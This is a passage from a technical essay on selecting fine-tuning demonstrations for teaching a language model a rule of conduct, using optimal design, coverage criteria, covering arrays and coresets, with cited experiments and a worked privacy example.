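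Treating embeddings as fixed is a further idealisation, since fine-tuning changes the layers that produce them. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial defence by showing that when training penalises distance from the pretrained weights, fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with a neural tangent kernel, which amounts to using a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's outputs. A linear approximation can therefore be reasonable when the weights move little. But its features include gradients for every trained layer, and the last-layer embedding supplies only part of them.

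### Tests against random selection

The first experiments by Deb and colleagues satisfy the theory's main assumption because they generate the text from a softmax model. The vocabulary has 20 tokens, each with a random ten-entry vector. FisherSFT needed 1,000 sentences to reach the maximum error that the best competing method reached with 2,000. When the vectors came from word2vec, an older system of word embeddings, FisherSFT needed 1,500 sentences to match the best competing method's mean error at 2,000. The competing methods included uniform random selection, two sampling methods based on density and clustering, and a D-optimal design that summed each sentence's vectors into one. FisherSFT's advantage over the D-optimal design suggests that treating tokens separately helps.

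The FisherSFT paper then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on subsets drawn from 10,000 sentences of Shakespeare. GPT-4o compared passages written by models trained on different subsets and chose the more fluent Shakespeare. It preferred the FisherSFT model to the one trained on randomly selected sentences 80% of the time at 100 sentences, 56% at 200, about 60% at 500 and 1,000, 64% at 2,000 and 74% at 5,000. All 18 comparisons with random selection and two other methods favoured FisherSFT. Each used only 100 opening phrases, so a result below about 60% could easily be luck, and six of the 18 fall below that level. The rise at 5,000 is odd, because about half of any random set of that size should also be in the FisherSFT set. A difference in sentence length could explain it.

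Two rival groups have since tested the approach on larger models. In *Aligning the Query Space*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the FisherSFT authors' code on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *SPICE*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected from 97,500 examples of mathematics, code and general instructions, and averaged scores on eight benchmarks. Their comparison includes a method they label "Fisher" and credit to Deb and colleagues.

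| Test | Share selected | Random | FisherSFT or "Fisher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B (Dong and colleagues) | 2.5% | 37.76 | 33.89 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B (Dong and colleagues) | 2.5% | 78.32 | 76.65 |
| Eight benchmarks, Qwen2-7B (Chang and colleagues) | 10% | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| Eight benchmarks, LLaMA2-7B (Chang and colleagues) | 10% | 30.1 | 30.3 |

Both groups were promoting their own methods, but they had no obvious reason to favour random selection over FisherSFT. On this evidence, the large savings in the softmax experiments do not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. This may be because D-optimal designs favour extreme feature vectors. An extreme setting is informative in a planned experiment, but an extreme example in a collected pool may simply be strange or badly written. Dong and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their method selects varied examples that GPT-4o also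 rates highly for quality, and it scored 42.99 and 81.58 in the two GSM8K tests above.

Chang and colleagues blame conflicts between examples. Their method also maximises a log determinant, but it replaces embeddings with gradients of the training loss. It calculates these gradients from instruction–response pairs with a smaller model, so it needs the responses in advance (*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, 2026). It subtracts a penalty when an example's gradient points against the average gradient of the examples already chosen. This raised the eight-benchmark averages to 58.0 and 31.1, above the 56.4 and 30.8 from training on the whole pool. Removing the penalty lowered performance.

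The penalty could do harm when the demonstrations teach a rule with exceptions. Two requests without consent that differ only in whether safety is at stake need opposite responses, so their gradients may point in nearly opposite directions. A log determinant treats opposite vectors as duplicates, because (−g)(−g)ᵀ = ggᵀ. Once the method has chosen the ordinary refusal, the emergency would add little to the log determinant and would also be penalised for conflict, even though this pair best teaches the exception.

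Of the eight benchmarks, the two that come closest to measuring behaviour are TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and IFEval, which checks whether it follows explicit instructions. Compared with random selection, "Fisher" raised the IFEval score from 28.3 to 30.6 on Qwen2-7B and from 20.7 to 22.0 on LLaMA2-7B. TruthfulQA scores barely changed, rising by 0.2 points on one model and falling by 0.7 on the other. None of these experiments trains a model on demonstrations of a value and then tests it in unfamiliar situations, so they give little evidence on whether an informative set would teach the privacy rule.

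### Designing for stated prompts

FisherSFT tries to learn about every direction in the embedding space. A transductive design instead chooses examples to improve the response to particular prompts that the designer has named. Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, call their version SIFT. Let f(x) be the embedding of a text, x* the target prompt and M the information matrix of the chosen examples. SIFT greedily adds the example that most reduces

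σ²(x*) = λ′ f(x*)ᵀ(λ′I + M)⁻¹f(x*).

This is the prediction variance from optimal design, evaluated at one prompt, with λ′I added to the information matrix. (The paper's formula for λ′ divides by the smallest eigenvalue of diag(q) − qqᵀ, which is zero, so this theory also needs restricted weights. The experiments simply set λ′ to 0.01.)

Retrieving the examples most similar to the target, the obvious alternative, may return examples that repeat each other. In the paper's example, the prompt is a question about Michael Jordan's age and how many children he has. Nearest-neighbour retrieval returns his age and date of birth, while SIFT returns his age and the number of his children.

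The constant λ′ controls how soon repeating an example stops being useful. Suppose the target is (0.8, 0.6) and the pool contains copies of A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). With λ′ = 0.01, choosing A twice leaves an uncertainty of 0.36, while choosing A and B leaves 0.01. With λ′ = 10, each example reduces uncertainty only a little, so repeating A, the more relevant one, leaves slightly less uncertainty than choosing A and B (0.89 against 0.91).

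Hübotter and colleagues tested SIFT on the Pile, a large collection of text with 210 million training sequences. For each test text, they retrieved 200 similar sequences, selected 50 and took one training step on each. They measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With GPT-2, SIFT reduced it to 73.5% of the original model's value, compared with 78.3% for nearest neighbours. A third method repeatedly chose the candidate that was itself most uncertain, as greedy D-optimal selection does, and reached 80.2% from the same 200 candidates. Aiming at a stated target therefore helped more than seeking information in general. The gains varied by subject, from very large on grant applications to none on legal texts. Because the training is short, fixed embeddings are a more plausible assumption here than in ordinary fine-tuning.

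A developer teaching values could name emergencies and other serious cases as targets, even if they are rare in the pool. SIFT's uncertainty would then indicate whether the pool can teach the right response at all. Hübotter and colleagues prove that this uncertainty falls towards an "irreducible" level, the level that would remain after unlimited training on the pool.

Whether this warning works depends on the feature map. Suppose the privacy pool contains no request in which safety is at stake, and the target is an emergency without consent. If the features are a constant, consent, safety and their product, coded as +1 and −1, the target is perpendicular to every request in the pool, so all of the initial uncertainty remains. This correctly shows that the pool is useless for this case. If the features are instead a constant and the ten separate answers, only 2/11 (18%) of the uncertainty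 remains. A linear model trained on the pool with these features would decline to help in the emergency, with low reported uncertainty.

### Designing comparisons of responses

Developers also teach behaviour by asking people which of several responses they prefer and training a reward model to predict the answers. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, ask which comparisons to buy with a limited budget. For two responses with feature vectors x₁ and x₂, they assume that a person prefers the first with probability

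1 / (1 + exp(−(x₁ − x₂)ᵀθ)).

A comparison thus carries information only about the difference x₁ − x₂, and anything the two responses share cancels out. When people rank longer lists, each list contributes a matrix with one column for every pair. The authors prove a version of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem for such matrices, so one distribution over lists is again both D-optimal and G-optimal. It needs at most p(p + 1)/2 distinct lists. As in FisherSFT, the true information depends on the unknown θ, so the authors replace this information with a lower bound that does not depend on θ.

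In the privacy example, each comparison might pair "share" with "decline" for the same request. If each option's features are the request's features multiplied by +1 for sharing and −1 for declining, the difference between the two options is twice the request's feature vector. The best requests for comparisons are then also the best for demonstrations.

The authors tested the design on 2,000 questions from each of two preference datasets. On Nectar, which has several model-written answers per question, it needed 150 rankings to match the best rival's result with 500. On Anthropic's dataset of paired assistant responses, it needed 300 comparisons to match what the best rivals, including random choice, achieved with 1,000. However, the authors simulated the feedback using the same kind of preference model that the design assumes, so the experiments show that the design reduces the feedback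 needed if that model is right. Real people may disagree or care about something missing from the features. The authors leave training a language model's reward model to future work.

### A pretrained model as prior information

A pretrained model has learned a great deal before it receives any demonstrations. Optimal design can represent this knowledge by adding a prior information matrix A to the information matrix M from the new examples. FisherSFT uses a minimal prior, starting from the identity matrix. SIFT assumes a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights, which acts as a prior centred on those weights. Both treat every direction in the embedding space as equally well known.

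A more detailed prior would shift the design towards the directions with the least prior information. Kleywegt, Milz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Spectral Design with Prior Information*, solve this problem when the new feature vectors may be any vectors of length at most one. Suppose the prior contains information 9, 4 and 1 in three perpendicular directions, and the budget allows four new vectors. The best design adds nothing to the first direction, 0.5 to the second and 3.5 to the third, for totals of 9, 4.5 and 4.5. The determinant is then 182, compared with 129 if the new information is split equally. They prove that the same set of vectors is optimal under the D, A and E criteria. This result does not apply when the vectors must come from a finite pool, as they usually must for a developer.

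The larger problem for teaching values is that A measures how firmly a view is established in the model, whether or not it is the intended one. Suppose the pretrained model has a weight of −1 in the first direction, where the developers want +1. If that prior is equivalent to nine demonstrations, then m new demonstrations move the estimate to (m − 9)/(m + 9), which becomes positive only after the ninth. The optimal design provides none, because the direction already counts as well known under A. The cheese experiment by Li and colleagues showed a related effect, in which earlier training determined what identical demonstrations taught. A designer should therefore count prior information only where tests show that the pretrained model already behaves as intended, and plan extra demonstrations where it does not.

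### Information when responses contain little noise

Classical designs reduce the effect of random error in the responses. If experts write demonstrations of values carefully and review each other's work, the demonstrations may contain very little random error, at least in the decision to share or decline. In a linear model without noise, any p examples with linearly independent feature vectors determine the weights exactly, so increasing a determinant that is already above zero doesn't make the estimated weights more accurate.

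When there are fewer examples than weights, many settings of the weights fit all the demonstrations. Suppose training picks the one closest to the pretrained weights. If the correct weights are within a distance B of the pretrained ones, the error at a new prompt x is at most

B × (distance from f(x) to the span of the chosen feature vectors),

where the span is the set of all weighted sums of those vectors. SIFT's σ(x) approaches this distance as λ′ shrinks to zero. Without noise, an informative set is therefore one whose span comes close to the prompts that matter, which makes optimal design much more like a coverage criterion.

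The guarantee still requires the correct response to be a weighted sum of the features. The twelve requests of the Plackett–Burman design span all eleven dimensions of the separate-effects model, so the distance is zero for every request in the pool. The fitted formula still makes errors because the model has no term for the product of consent and safety.

Information can also be defined as how well a response distinguishes between rules that might be correct. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) uses this definition to choose questions for a person, averaging the gain in knowledge over the possible answers. If the answers contain no noise, the average gain equals the uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a developer thinks that the model will learn either "share if and only if there is consent" or "share if there is consent or safety is at stake", with equal probability.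 A request without consent where safety is at stake then carries one bit of information. The other three combinations of consent and safety carry none, because both rules give the same answer, but the D-optimal design spends three-quarters of the budget on them. The calculation requires a list of plausible wrong rules, and a developer who leaves one out will not choose the prompts that expose it.

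## What do coverage criteria and coresets guarantee?

A developer who cannot list the plausible wrong rules can still use a coverage criterion to put a demonstration near every part of the pool. Simple algorithms provably come close to the best possible value of such a criterion. Theorems about whether a good value makes a trained model behave well rest on much stronger assumptions.

### The k-centre objective

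Let d(x, z) be the distance between the feature vectors of prompts x and z. The k-centre objective is to find the set S of k prompts with the smallest covering radius,

r(S) = max_{x in pool} min_{z in S} d(x, z).

The covering radius is the distance from the worst-covered prompt to its nearest chosen prompt. Finding the set of a given size with the smallest radius is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in practical time. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) used this objective to decide which images people should label. Its method starts with a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the example farthest from its nearest chosen example. The resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible.

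To prove the bound, suppose the greedy algorithm stops at radius r, so that some prompt is at distance r or more from every chosen one. Each chosen prompt was the farthest one left when the algorithm added it, so it was at least r from the prompts chosen before it. The k chosen prompts and this distant prompt are therefore all at least r apart. The best set covers the pool with k balls of some radius r*, so two of these k + 1 prompts must lie in the same ball. Those two are at most 2r* apart, so r ≤ 2r*.

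The k-centre objective depends only on the worst-covered prompt, so it favours outliers. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 600 points in a plane, where all five points selected by k-centre are outliers. This can help or hurt a developer teaching values. A garbled message would waste an expert's time, but a strange emergency may be exactly the case that needs a demonstration, and distance alone is not enough to distinguish them. Sener and Savarese reduce the problem by letting up to one example in 10,000 stay uncovered.

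### Facility location and diminishing returns

Facility location replaces the worst case with a total. Given a similarity w(x, z) that is never negative, it scores a set by

F(S) = Σ_{x in pool} max_{z in S} w(x, z).

Each prompt in the pool counts through its most similar chosen prompt, much as each customer uses the nearest warehouse.

The two objectives can lead to very different choices. Suppose the pool has 100 messages on a line, with 60 at position 0, 39 at 1 and one at 5, and the budget is two. The best k-centre sets include the message at 5, because leaving it out would make the radius 4 instead of 1. Facility location with similarity exp(−d²) selects one message at 0 and one at 1, for a score of 99.0. Replacing the message at 1 with the one at 5 would lower the score to 75.3. The message at 5 contributes at most 1 to the total, however important it is.

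Facility location is submodular, like the log determinant, so the gain from adding any item z never increases as the set grows. For each prompt x in the pool, adding z raises x's contribution only by the amount, if any, by which w(x, z) exceeds x's best similarity to the current set. That best similarity never falls as the set grows, so the gain for x cannot increase. The total gain is the sum of these gains over the pool, so it cannot increase either.

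Because F is submodular, a set of k prompts chosen greedily by largest gain scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum for that size. Let S* be the best set of size k and S the current greedy set. Adding all of S* to S would bring the score to at least F(S*), because extra prompts never lower it. By diminishing returns, the k members of S* together add no more than the sum of their separate gains, so at least one of them must close 1/k or more of the gap between F(S) and F(S*). The greedy choice closes at least as much. After k steps, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)^k F(S*), which is less than F(S*)/e.

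The argument fails if an extra example can lower the score. In *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026) use such a score to choose 1,350 of 270,000 examples. It rewards relevance to a target task and subtracts a penalty for similarity among the chosen examples. The score is submodular, but a redundant example lowers it, so they don't claim the theoretical guarantee for their greedy algorithm.

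### Choosing the kernel width

The result of facility location depends heavily on how quickly similarity falls with distance. Bhatt and colleagues use

w(x, z) = exp(−d(x, z)²/γ),

where γ is the kernel width. For two prompts whose squared distance is 0.01, the similarity is 0.999 at γ = 10 but only 0.007 at γ = 0.002.

If γ is too large, every prompt resembles every other. The first choice then captures nearly the whole score, and later choices are almost arbitrary. The 63% guarantee still holds but is useless, because almost any set would satisfy it. If γ is too small, each prompt resembles only itself. Every choice then adds about 1 to the score, so the order of choices is arbitrary.

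Before anyone writes a response, Bhatt and colleagues look for a width between these extremes by running the greedy algorithm with several widths and plotting the gain from each added prompt. At γ = 10 the gains became very small before the algorithm had chosen 1,000 prompts, and at γ = 1 before it had chosen 10,000. For γ between 0.001 and 0.01, the gains stayed fairly steady up to 45,000 prompts, so this was the range to use.

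Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, found the same two failures with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. They keep only the largest similarities for each prompt and set the rest to zero. The gains collapse if they keep too many, and the order becomes nearly arbitrary if they keep too few. They used facility location to choose 70 to 200 test questions from 61,498 benchmark prompts, and these sets reproduced the full benchmark scores of 18 models better than sets chosen by twelve other methods. This is good evidence that facility location summarises a pool well even with a tiny budget. Training is a harder test, because a set that summarises the pool well may not be the set a model learns most from.

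### A test on instruction data

Bhatt and colleagues describe their work as the first use of experimental design for supervised fine-tuning. They drew their pool of 99,000 prompts from FLAN V2, a collection of instructions covering many tasks. The prompts already had responses, but the selection methods did not use them. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and tested it on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

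| Selection | MMLU, 20,000 | MMLU, 30,000 | MMLU, 45,000 | BBH, 20,000 | BBH, 30,000 | BBH, 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.33 | 44.91 | 45.99 | 38.95 | 39.42 | 39.44 |
| k-centre | 43.77 | 46.14 | 46.27 | 37.44 | 38.35 | 38.60 |
| Facility location, γ = 0.002 | 45.08 | 47.12 | 47.63 | 38.33 | 41.12 | 41.30 |

Training on 90,000 random examples gave 47.76 on MMLU and 40.49 on BBH, and facility location roughly matched those scores with half as many responses. At 45,000, it beat random choice by nearly four standard errors on MMLU and a little over two on BBH. The exact width hardly mattered within the chosen range. Four widths from 0.001 to 0.004 all beat random choice on both tests at 45,000, and 0.003 did slightly better than the 0.002 used in the main comparison.

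K-centre did worse. On BBH, it scored below random choice at every budget, and at 20,000 it scored slightly below the model before fine-tuning, which scored 37.66. Its tendency to pick outliers could explain this, although the experiment did not isolate the cause. Facility location also scored lower with cosine similarity than with the chosen width, reaching 47.01 and 40.46 at the largest budget. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the objective had saturated.

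The experiment is only loosely relevant to someone planning a few dozen demonstrations. Its smallest budget was a fifth of the pool, and at that size facility location led by less than a point on MMLU and trailed on BBH. Both tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether coverage helps a model learn a rule of conduct.

### From covering radius to error

Sener and Savarese supply a theorem linking the k-centre radius to a model's errors. It applies to classification, and it makes these assumptions:

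- The N examples in the pool are independent draws from one distribution, and each has one of C labels.
- For a fixed label and fixed model parameters, the loss changes by at most λ_ℓ per unit of distance between inputs, and it never exceeds L.
- The probability of each label changes by at most λ_η per unit of distance.
- Every example in the pool lies within distance δ of a chosen one.
- The trained model has zero loss on every chosen example.

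Then, with probability at least 1 − α,

|average loss on the pool − average loss on the chosen set| ≤ δ(λ_ℓ + λ_η L C) + √(L² ln(1/α)/(2N)).

Since the loss on the chosen set is zero, the left side is the average loss on the pool. The number of chosen examples does not appear on the right, so an extra label improves the bound only if it reduces the radius δ.

The proof compares each pool example with a chosen example, its neighbour, no more than δ away. Replacing the example's label probabilities with the neighbour's changes the expected loss by at most δλ_η L C. Moving from the example's position to the neighbour's changes it by at most δλ_ℓ. The remaining term is the neighbour's loss, which the proof takes to be zero. This requires an extra condition, that the neighbour's label is certain. If experts could reasonably give either of two responses to a chosen prompt, a model can have zero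 loss on the demonstrated response but not on the other one as well. The square-root term in the bound accounts for chance in the pool's labels.

The smoothness assumptions are the main obstacle for teaching rules. If distance on the privacy example's ten-feature map is the number of answers that differ, two requests that differ only in whether there is consent are at distance 1. That change can turn the right response from "decline" to "share", so λ_η is at least 1. Any request that isn't demonstrated is at least 1 away from the nearest demonstration, so with two labels and a maximum loss of 1, the bound is at least 2. The loss can't exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the developers demonstrate all 1,024 requests.

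The theorem fits language models poorly for other reasons. Sener and Savarese prove that the loss is smooth for convolutional networks, an architecture for images, when the loss is the distance between predicted and true probabilities. Their theory does not extend to cross-entropy, the usual loss in fine-tuning. Their smoothness constant also includes a factor for every layer, so a factor of 2 per layer multiplies the constant by about a billion over thirty layers. They note that shrinking the network's weights reduces this factor without changing the predicted labels. But smaller weights also push the predicted probabilities towards equality, which conflicts with the assumption of zero loss on the chosen examples.

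Yehuda and colleagues give a simpler bound, for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest demonstration. Call a ball pure if every point in it has the same label as its centre. The classifier's error rate is at most

(share of cases farther than δ from every demonstration) + (share of cases whose ball of radius δ is not pure).

A larger radius reduces the first term and raises the second, so they fix a radius at which an estimated 95% of balls are pure, using clusters in place of the unknown labels to make the estimate. They then choose examples greedily to cover as much of the pool as possible. In their image experiments, this method worked much better than k-centre selection at very small budgets. Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, replace the sharp edge of the ball with a gradual decline in coverage, which makes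 the result less sensitive to the radius.

In the privacy example, the bound depends almost entirely on the feature map. With all ten features and a radius of one step, only the 256 requests with both consent and danger have pure balls. With a radius below one step, every ball is pure but each demonstration covers only its own request. Twenty demonstrations then guarantee, at best, an error rate of no more than 98%, although an assistant that always shared would be wrong only 25% of the time. If the map has only consent and safety, four demonstrations cover every case exactly and the bound is zero.

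### The cost of dimension

The number of demonstrations needed for complete coverage grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose requests vary continuously in two respects, such as the severity of an emergency and the sensitivity of the information, and a designer divides each scale into ten steps. Covering every combination of steps takes 10² = 100 demonstrations with these two scales, and 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, with ten scales. Improving an existing set also becomes harder with more features, since halving the covering radius of an evenly filled space takes roughly four times as many demonstrations in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

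Real prompts are spread unevenly through their feature space. If they form a few hundred tight clusters, a few hundred demonstrations can lie close to every prompt, even when the vectors have thousands of entries. The guarantee then applies only to the clusters in the pool, and an unfamiliar situation may lie far from all of those clusters.

### Covering arrays

Software testers similarly face too many combinations of features to test them all, so they often cover only the combinations within small groups of features. A covering array is a table in which each column is a feature and each row is a test. If the array has strength t, then for any t columns, every possible combination of their values appears in at least one row. Engineers also use these arrays to test hardware and networks, according to *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025).

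Six requests are enough to include every combination of values for any two of the ten privacy features, whereas including every combination of all ten takes 1,024 requests. The table shows one such set of six requests, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Consent | Safety | Polite | Long | Night | English | Name | Hurry | Relative | Phone | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Decline |
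| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Share |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Share |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Share |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Share |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Decline |

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes the construction. The first row is all zeros, which covers "no, no" for every pair of features. Each feature has a 1 in a different set of three of the other five rows, and there are ten such sets. Any two of these sets share at least one row, which covers "yes, yes", and neither contains the other, which covers "yes, no" and "no, yes".

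The size of these arrays grows very slowly with the number of features. By the same construction, twelve requests can contain every pair of values for 462 features. Covering larger groups takes more requests. Six requests cannot contain every triple, because three yes/no features have eight combinations and each request shows only one of them. For ten features, Lawrence and colleagues give a minimum of 12 requests to cover triples and 24 to cover groups of four.

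In software, testing small combinations of values often seems to be enough. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency, reports that single values triggered 67% of the failures in one NASA database application. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and of up to three for 98%. Across the systems that NIST studied, no failure needed a combination of more than six. Exceptions to a moral rule may not follow the same pattern. NIST also warns that generating test inputs does not supply the correct outputs, just as generating prompts does not supply the correct responses.

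A more basic difference is that a test only has to expose a fault, while a demonstration has to teach something about cases that no one demonstrates. The six requests above include the emergency without consent, but five wrong rules of the form "share if A or B" also fit all six demonstrations. One of them, "share if the message is long or the asker gives a name", is wrong for 384 of the 1,024 requests.

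Twelve demonstrations that contain every combination of values of any three features rule out all five, along with every other wrong rule that uses at most two features. If a rival rule ignores both consent and safety, each combination of the features it does use appears in some demonstration with consent, where the assistant shares. To match these demonstrations, the rule would have to prescribe sharing in every case, which contradicts the refusals in the set. If the rival uses consent or safety, it and the right rule involve at most three features between them. The demonstrations contain every combination of those three, so any disagreement between the rules appears somewhere in the set. The twelve Plackett–Burman requests have this property because each triple of values occurs in them once or twice.

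If the developers knew only that the right rule used at most two features, 24 demonstrations covering every combination of values of any four features would be enough to identify it, since two such rules involve at most four features between them. This guarantee is much stronger than the ones based on distance, but it depends on the relevant features being in the table. It also covers only rules that use at most two features, and training can produce a rule that uses more. The least-squares fit to the Plackett–Burman requests, for example, gave weight to all ten features and made 111 errors.

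### Coresets

A coreset has to preserve the loss of the whole pool. Let P(θ) be the total loss on the pool when the model's parameters are θ, and let Q(θ) be the weighted total on the chosen examples. Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues (2018), in *On Coresets for Logistic Regression*, use the standard definition, under which the chosen examples form a (1 ± ε)-coreset if

(1 − ε)P(θ) ≤ Q(θ) ≤ (1 + ε)P(θ) for every θ.

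Training on a coreset is then nearly as good as training on the pool. If θ_Q minimises Q, its loss on the pool is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the lowest possible loss, or about 22% higher when ε = 0.1.

Sensitivity sampling is a common way to build coresets. The sensitivity of an example is the largest share of the pool's total loss that it can account for under any parameters:

sensitivity of xᵢ = max_θ ℓ(θ, xᵢ)/P(θ).

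The algorithm draws examples at random with probability proportional to an upper bound on their sensitivity. It uses bounds because computing exact sensitivities is often as hard as solving the original training problem. The algorithm is more likely to select an example that could dominate the loss than one of many near-duplicates. It then weights each selected example in inverse proportion to its selection probability, so the expected value of Q(θ) equals P(θ). The required sample size grows with the sum of the sensitivity bounds and with 1/ε².

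For some models the sum is too large for the method to help. Munteanu and colleagues prove that logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no responses, has no small coreset in general. For some pools of N examples, any coreset must have a size of at least order N/log N, even when each example has only two features. The proof uses a game in which Alice must send Bob enough information to recover any one of N secret bits. She can encode the bits as a logistic regression problem and send him a coreset of it, so a much smaller coreset would let her send fewer bits than the game requires.

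This happens in the privacy example. Take a logistic regression with a constant and a separate weight for each of the ten features. For each of 768 of the 1,024 requests, some setting of the weights gets that request wrong and every other request right. If the assistant should decline the request, one such setting gives 8 points for consent, 8 for danger and 1 for each of the other eight answers that matches the request, and the model shares when the total exceeds 7.5. That request scores 8, while the other requests the assistant should decline score at most 7. Multiplying all the weights and the constant by a large number then makes the loss on that request enormous and the loss on every other request almost zero. A subset that left the request out would have almost no loss, so it would not meet the definition of a coreset. Any coreset drawn from this pool must therefore include all 768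 requests.

Twelve demonstrations, by contrast, were enough to rule out every wrong two-feature rule. The coreset is so much larger because it must give an accurate loss for every setting of the weights, including settings that no sensible training run would reach.

Munteanu and colleagues also identify pools for which small coresets exist. For each setting of the weights, they add up how strongly the model favours wrong responses and divide by how strongly it favours right ones, and they call the largest such ratio μ. When μ is small, a coreset of size roughly proportional to μ√N is enough, up to factors for the number of features and the accuracy. *The Space Complexity of Approximating Logistic Loss* (2024) shows how to compute μ exactly with linear programming. But if some setting gets every example right, reversing its weights gets every example wrong, so μ is infinite. Consistent demonstrations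 of a clear rule can easily produce this situation, as the privacy pool does, so the guarantee suits noisy data better than careful demonstrations.

### Matching gradients

Training follows the gradient of the loss, so another approach is to preserve the gradient. Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, propose a method called CRAIG. It looks for a small set S and weights uⱼ such that

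‖Σ_{i in pool} ∇ℓᵢ(θ) − Σ_{j in S} uⱼ∇ℓⱼ(θ)‖ ≤ ε for every θ considered.

CRAIG assigns each pool example to a chosen example with a similar gradient, and the weight uⱼ is the number of examples assigned to j. The total error is then at most the sum of the differences within these pairs of gradients. Let Dᵢⱼ be the largest difference between the gradients of examples i and j over all the parameters considered. Minimising the sum of each pool example's smallest Dᵢⱼ over the chosen examples j is a facility location problem, with similarity defined as a constant minus Dᵢⱼ, so the same greedy algorithm applies.

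If the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with curvature of at least m), training on the chosen set ends within about 2ε/m of the best parameters for the pool. This theorem does not cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex. In the worst case, the set must contain almost the whole pool. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues report training up to six times faster for logistic regression and three times faster for neural networks. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) points out that matching gradients approximates the training update, so any improvement on new cases is indirect.

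For several linear models, the distance between two prompts limits the difference between their gradients, so CRAIG can use prompt distances in place of gradient differences. This works only when the two prompts call for the same response. Prompt distances would not separate an ordinary request without consent from an otherwise identical emergency. The gradients would, but they cannot be computed until someone has written the responses.

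### One case in 10,000

A small error in the total loss can hide a large error on a rare case. Suppose a pool of 10,000 demonstrations contains a single emergency, and each example has a loss between 0.1 and 5 under every model setting considered. The emergency's share of the total is largest when its loss is 5 and all the others are 0.1. The total is then 9,999 × 0.1 + 5 = 1,004.9, and the emergency contributes about 0.5% of it. A coreset with ε = 0.01 may therefore leave the emergency out, even if the trained model would then give the wrong response in every such emergency.

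The minimum loss of 0.1 allows this. If the settings include one where the other examples have a loss of 0.0001 each, the emergency accounts for 83% of the total loss, and the coreset has to represent it. The strict definition therefore protects rare cases that the model could fail on while fitting everything else. This is also why strict coresets can be nearly as large as the pool.

Practical methods usually offer a weaker guarantee. Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling*, estimate the pool's loss only under the current model. They group the examples into clusters, compute the loss at each cluster's centre, and favour examples that are far from their centre or in a high-loss cluster. If nearby examples have similar losses, a sample of order 1/ε² estimates the pool's total loss to within a fraction ε, plus ε times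 a term that grows with the spread of the clusters. They expect training on such a sample to resemble training on the pool, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

They also show why some assumption about similar losses is necessary. If one example, placed at random, has a loss of 1 and all the others have a loss of 0, a method that checks only a small fraction of the pool will probably miss it. An emergency that resembles ordinary refusals on the feature map, but that the model handles badly, comes close to this worst case.

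Developers who know which cases are serious can correct for rarity by weighting the losses before building the coreset. If the emergency in the pool of 10,000 has a weight of 1,000, its share of the total can reach 83% even with the minimum loss of 0.1, so a coreset with ε = 0.01 can no longer omit it. In facility location, developers can make the same correction by multiplying the emergency's term in the sum. In both methods, developers have to judge the weights themselves, because the distances between prompts and the frequencies in the pool don't indicate how much harm a wrong response would do.

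## How should the diversity of demonstrations be measured?

Researchers use "diversity" for at least three aims: spreading examples evenly over a space, matching the proportions of the pool, and varying the features that determine the right response while holding other features fixed. A set can do well on one aim and badly on another, so a developer has to choose an aim before choosing a measure.

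### Even spread, matched proportions and contrast

A criterion of even spread, such as the k-centre objective, gives a sparse region of the space as much attention as a crowded one. A matching criterion gives each region places in proportion to its size. For instance, *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) describes a method that sorts N instructions into clusters and gives a cluster of size n

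round(k × n/N)

places in a set of size k. Within each cluster, it picks the instructions to which a model's sampled answers differ most. Suppose safety is at stake in one privacy request in a hundred and the budget is twenty. If the emergencies form their own cluster, they are due 0.2 places, which rounds to none.

A formula in *Optimal Data Reduction under Information-Theoretic Criteria* (2025) measures how far a subset departs from the pool's proportions. The paper uses it to choose online reviews that reflect the opinions in a larger collection. If a share Pⱼ of the pool has property j and a share Qⱼ of the subset has it, the departure is

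Σⱼ Pⱼ |log(Pⱼ/Qⱼ)|.

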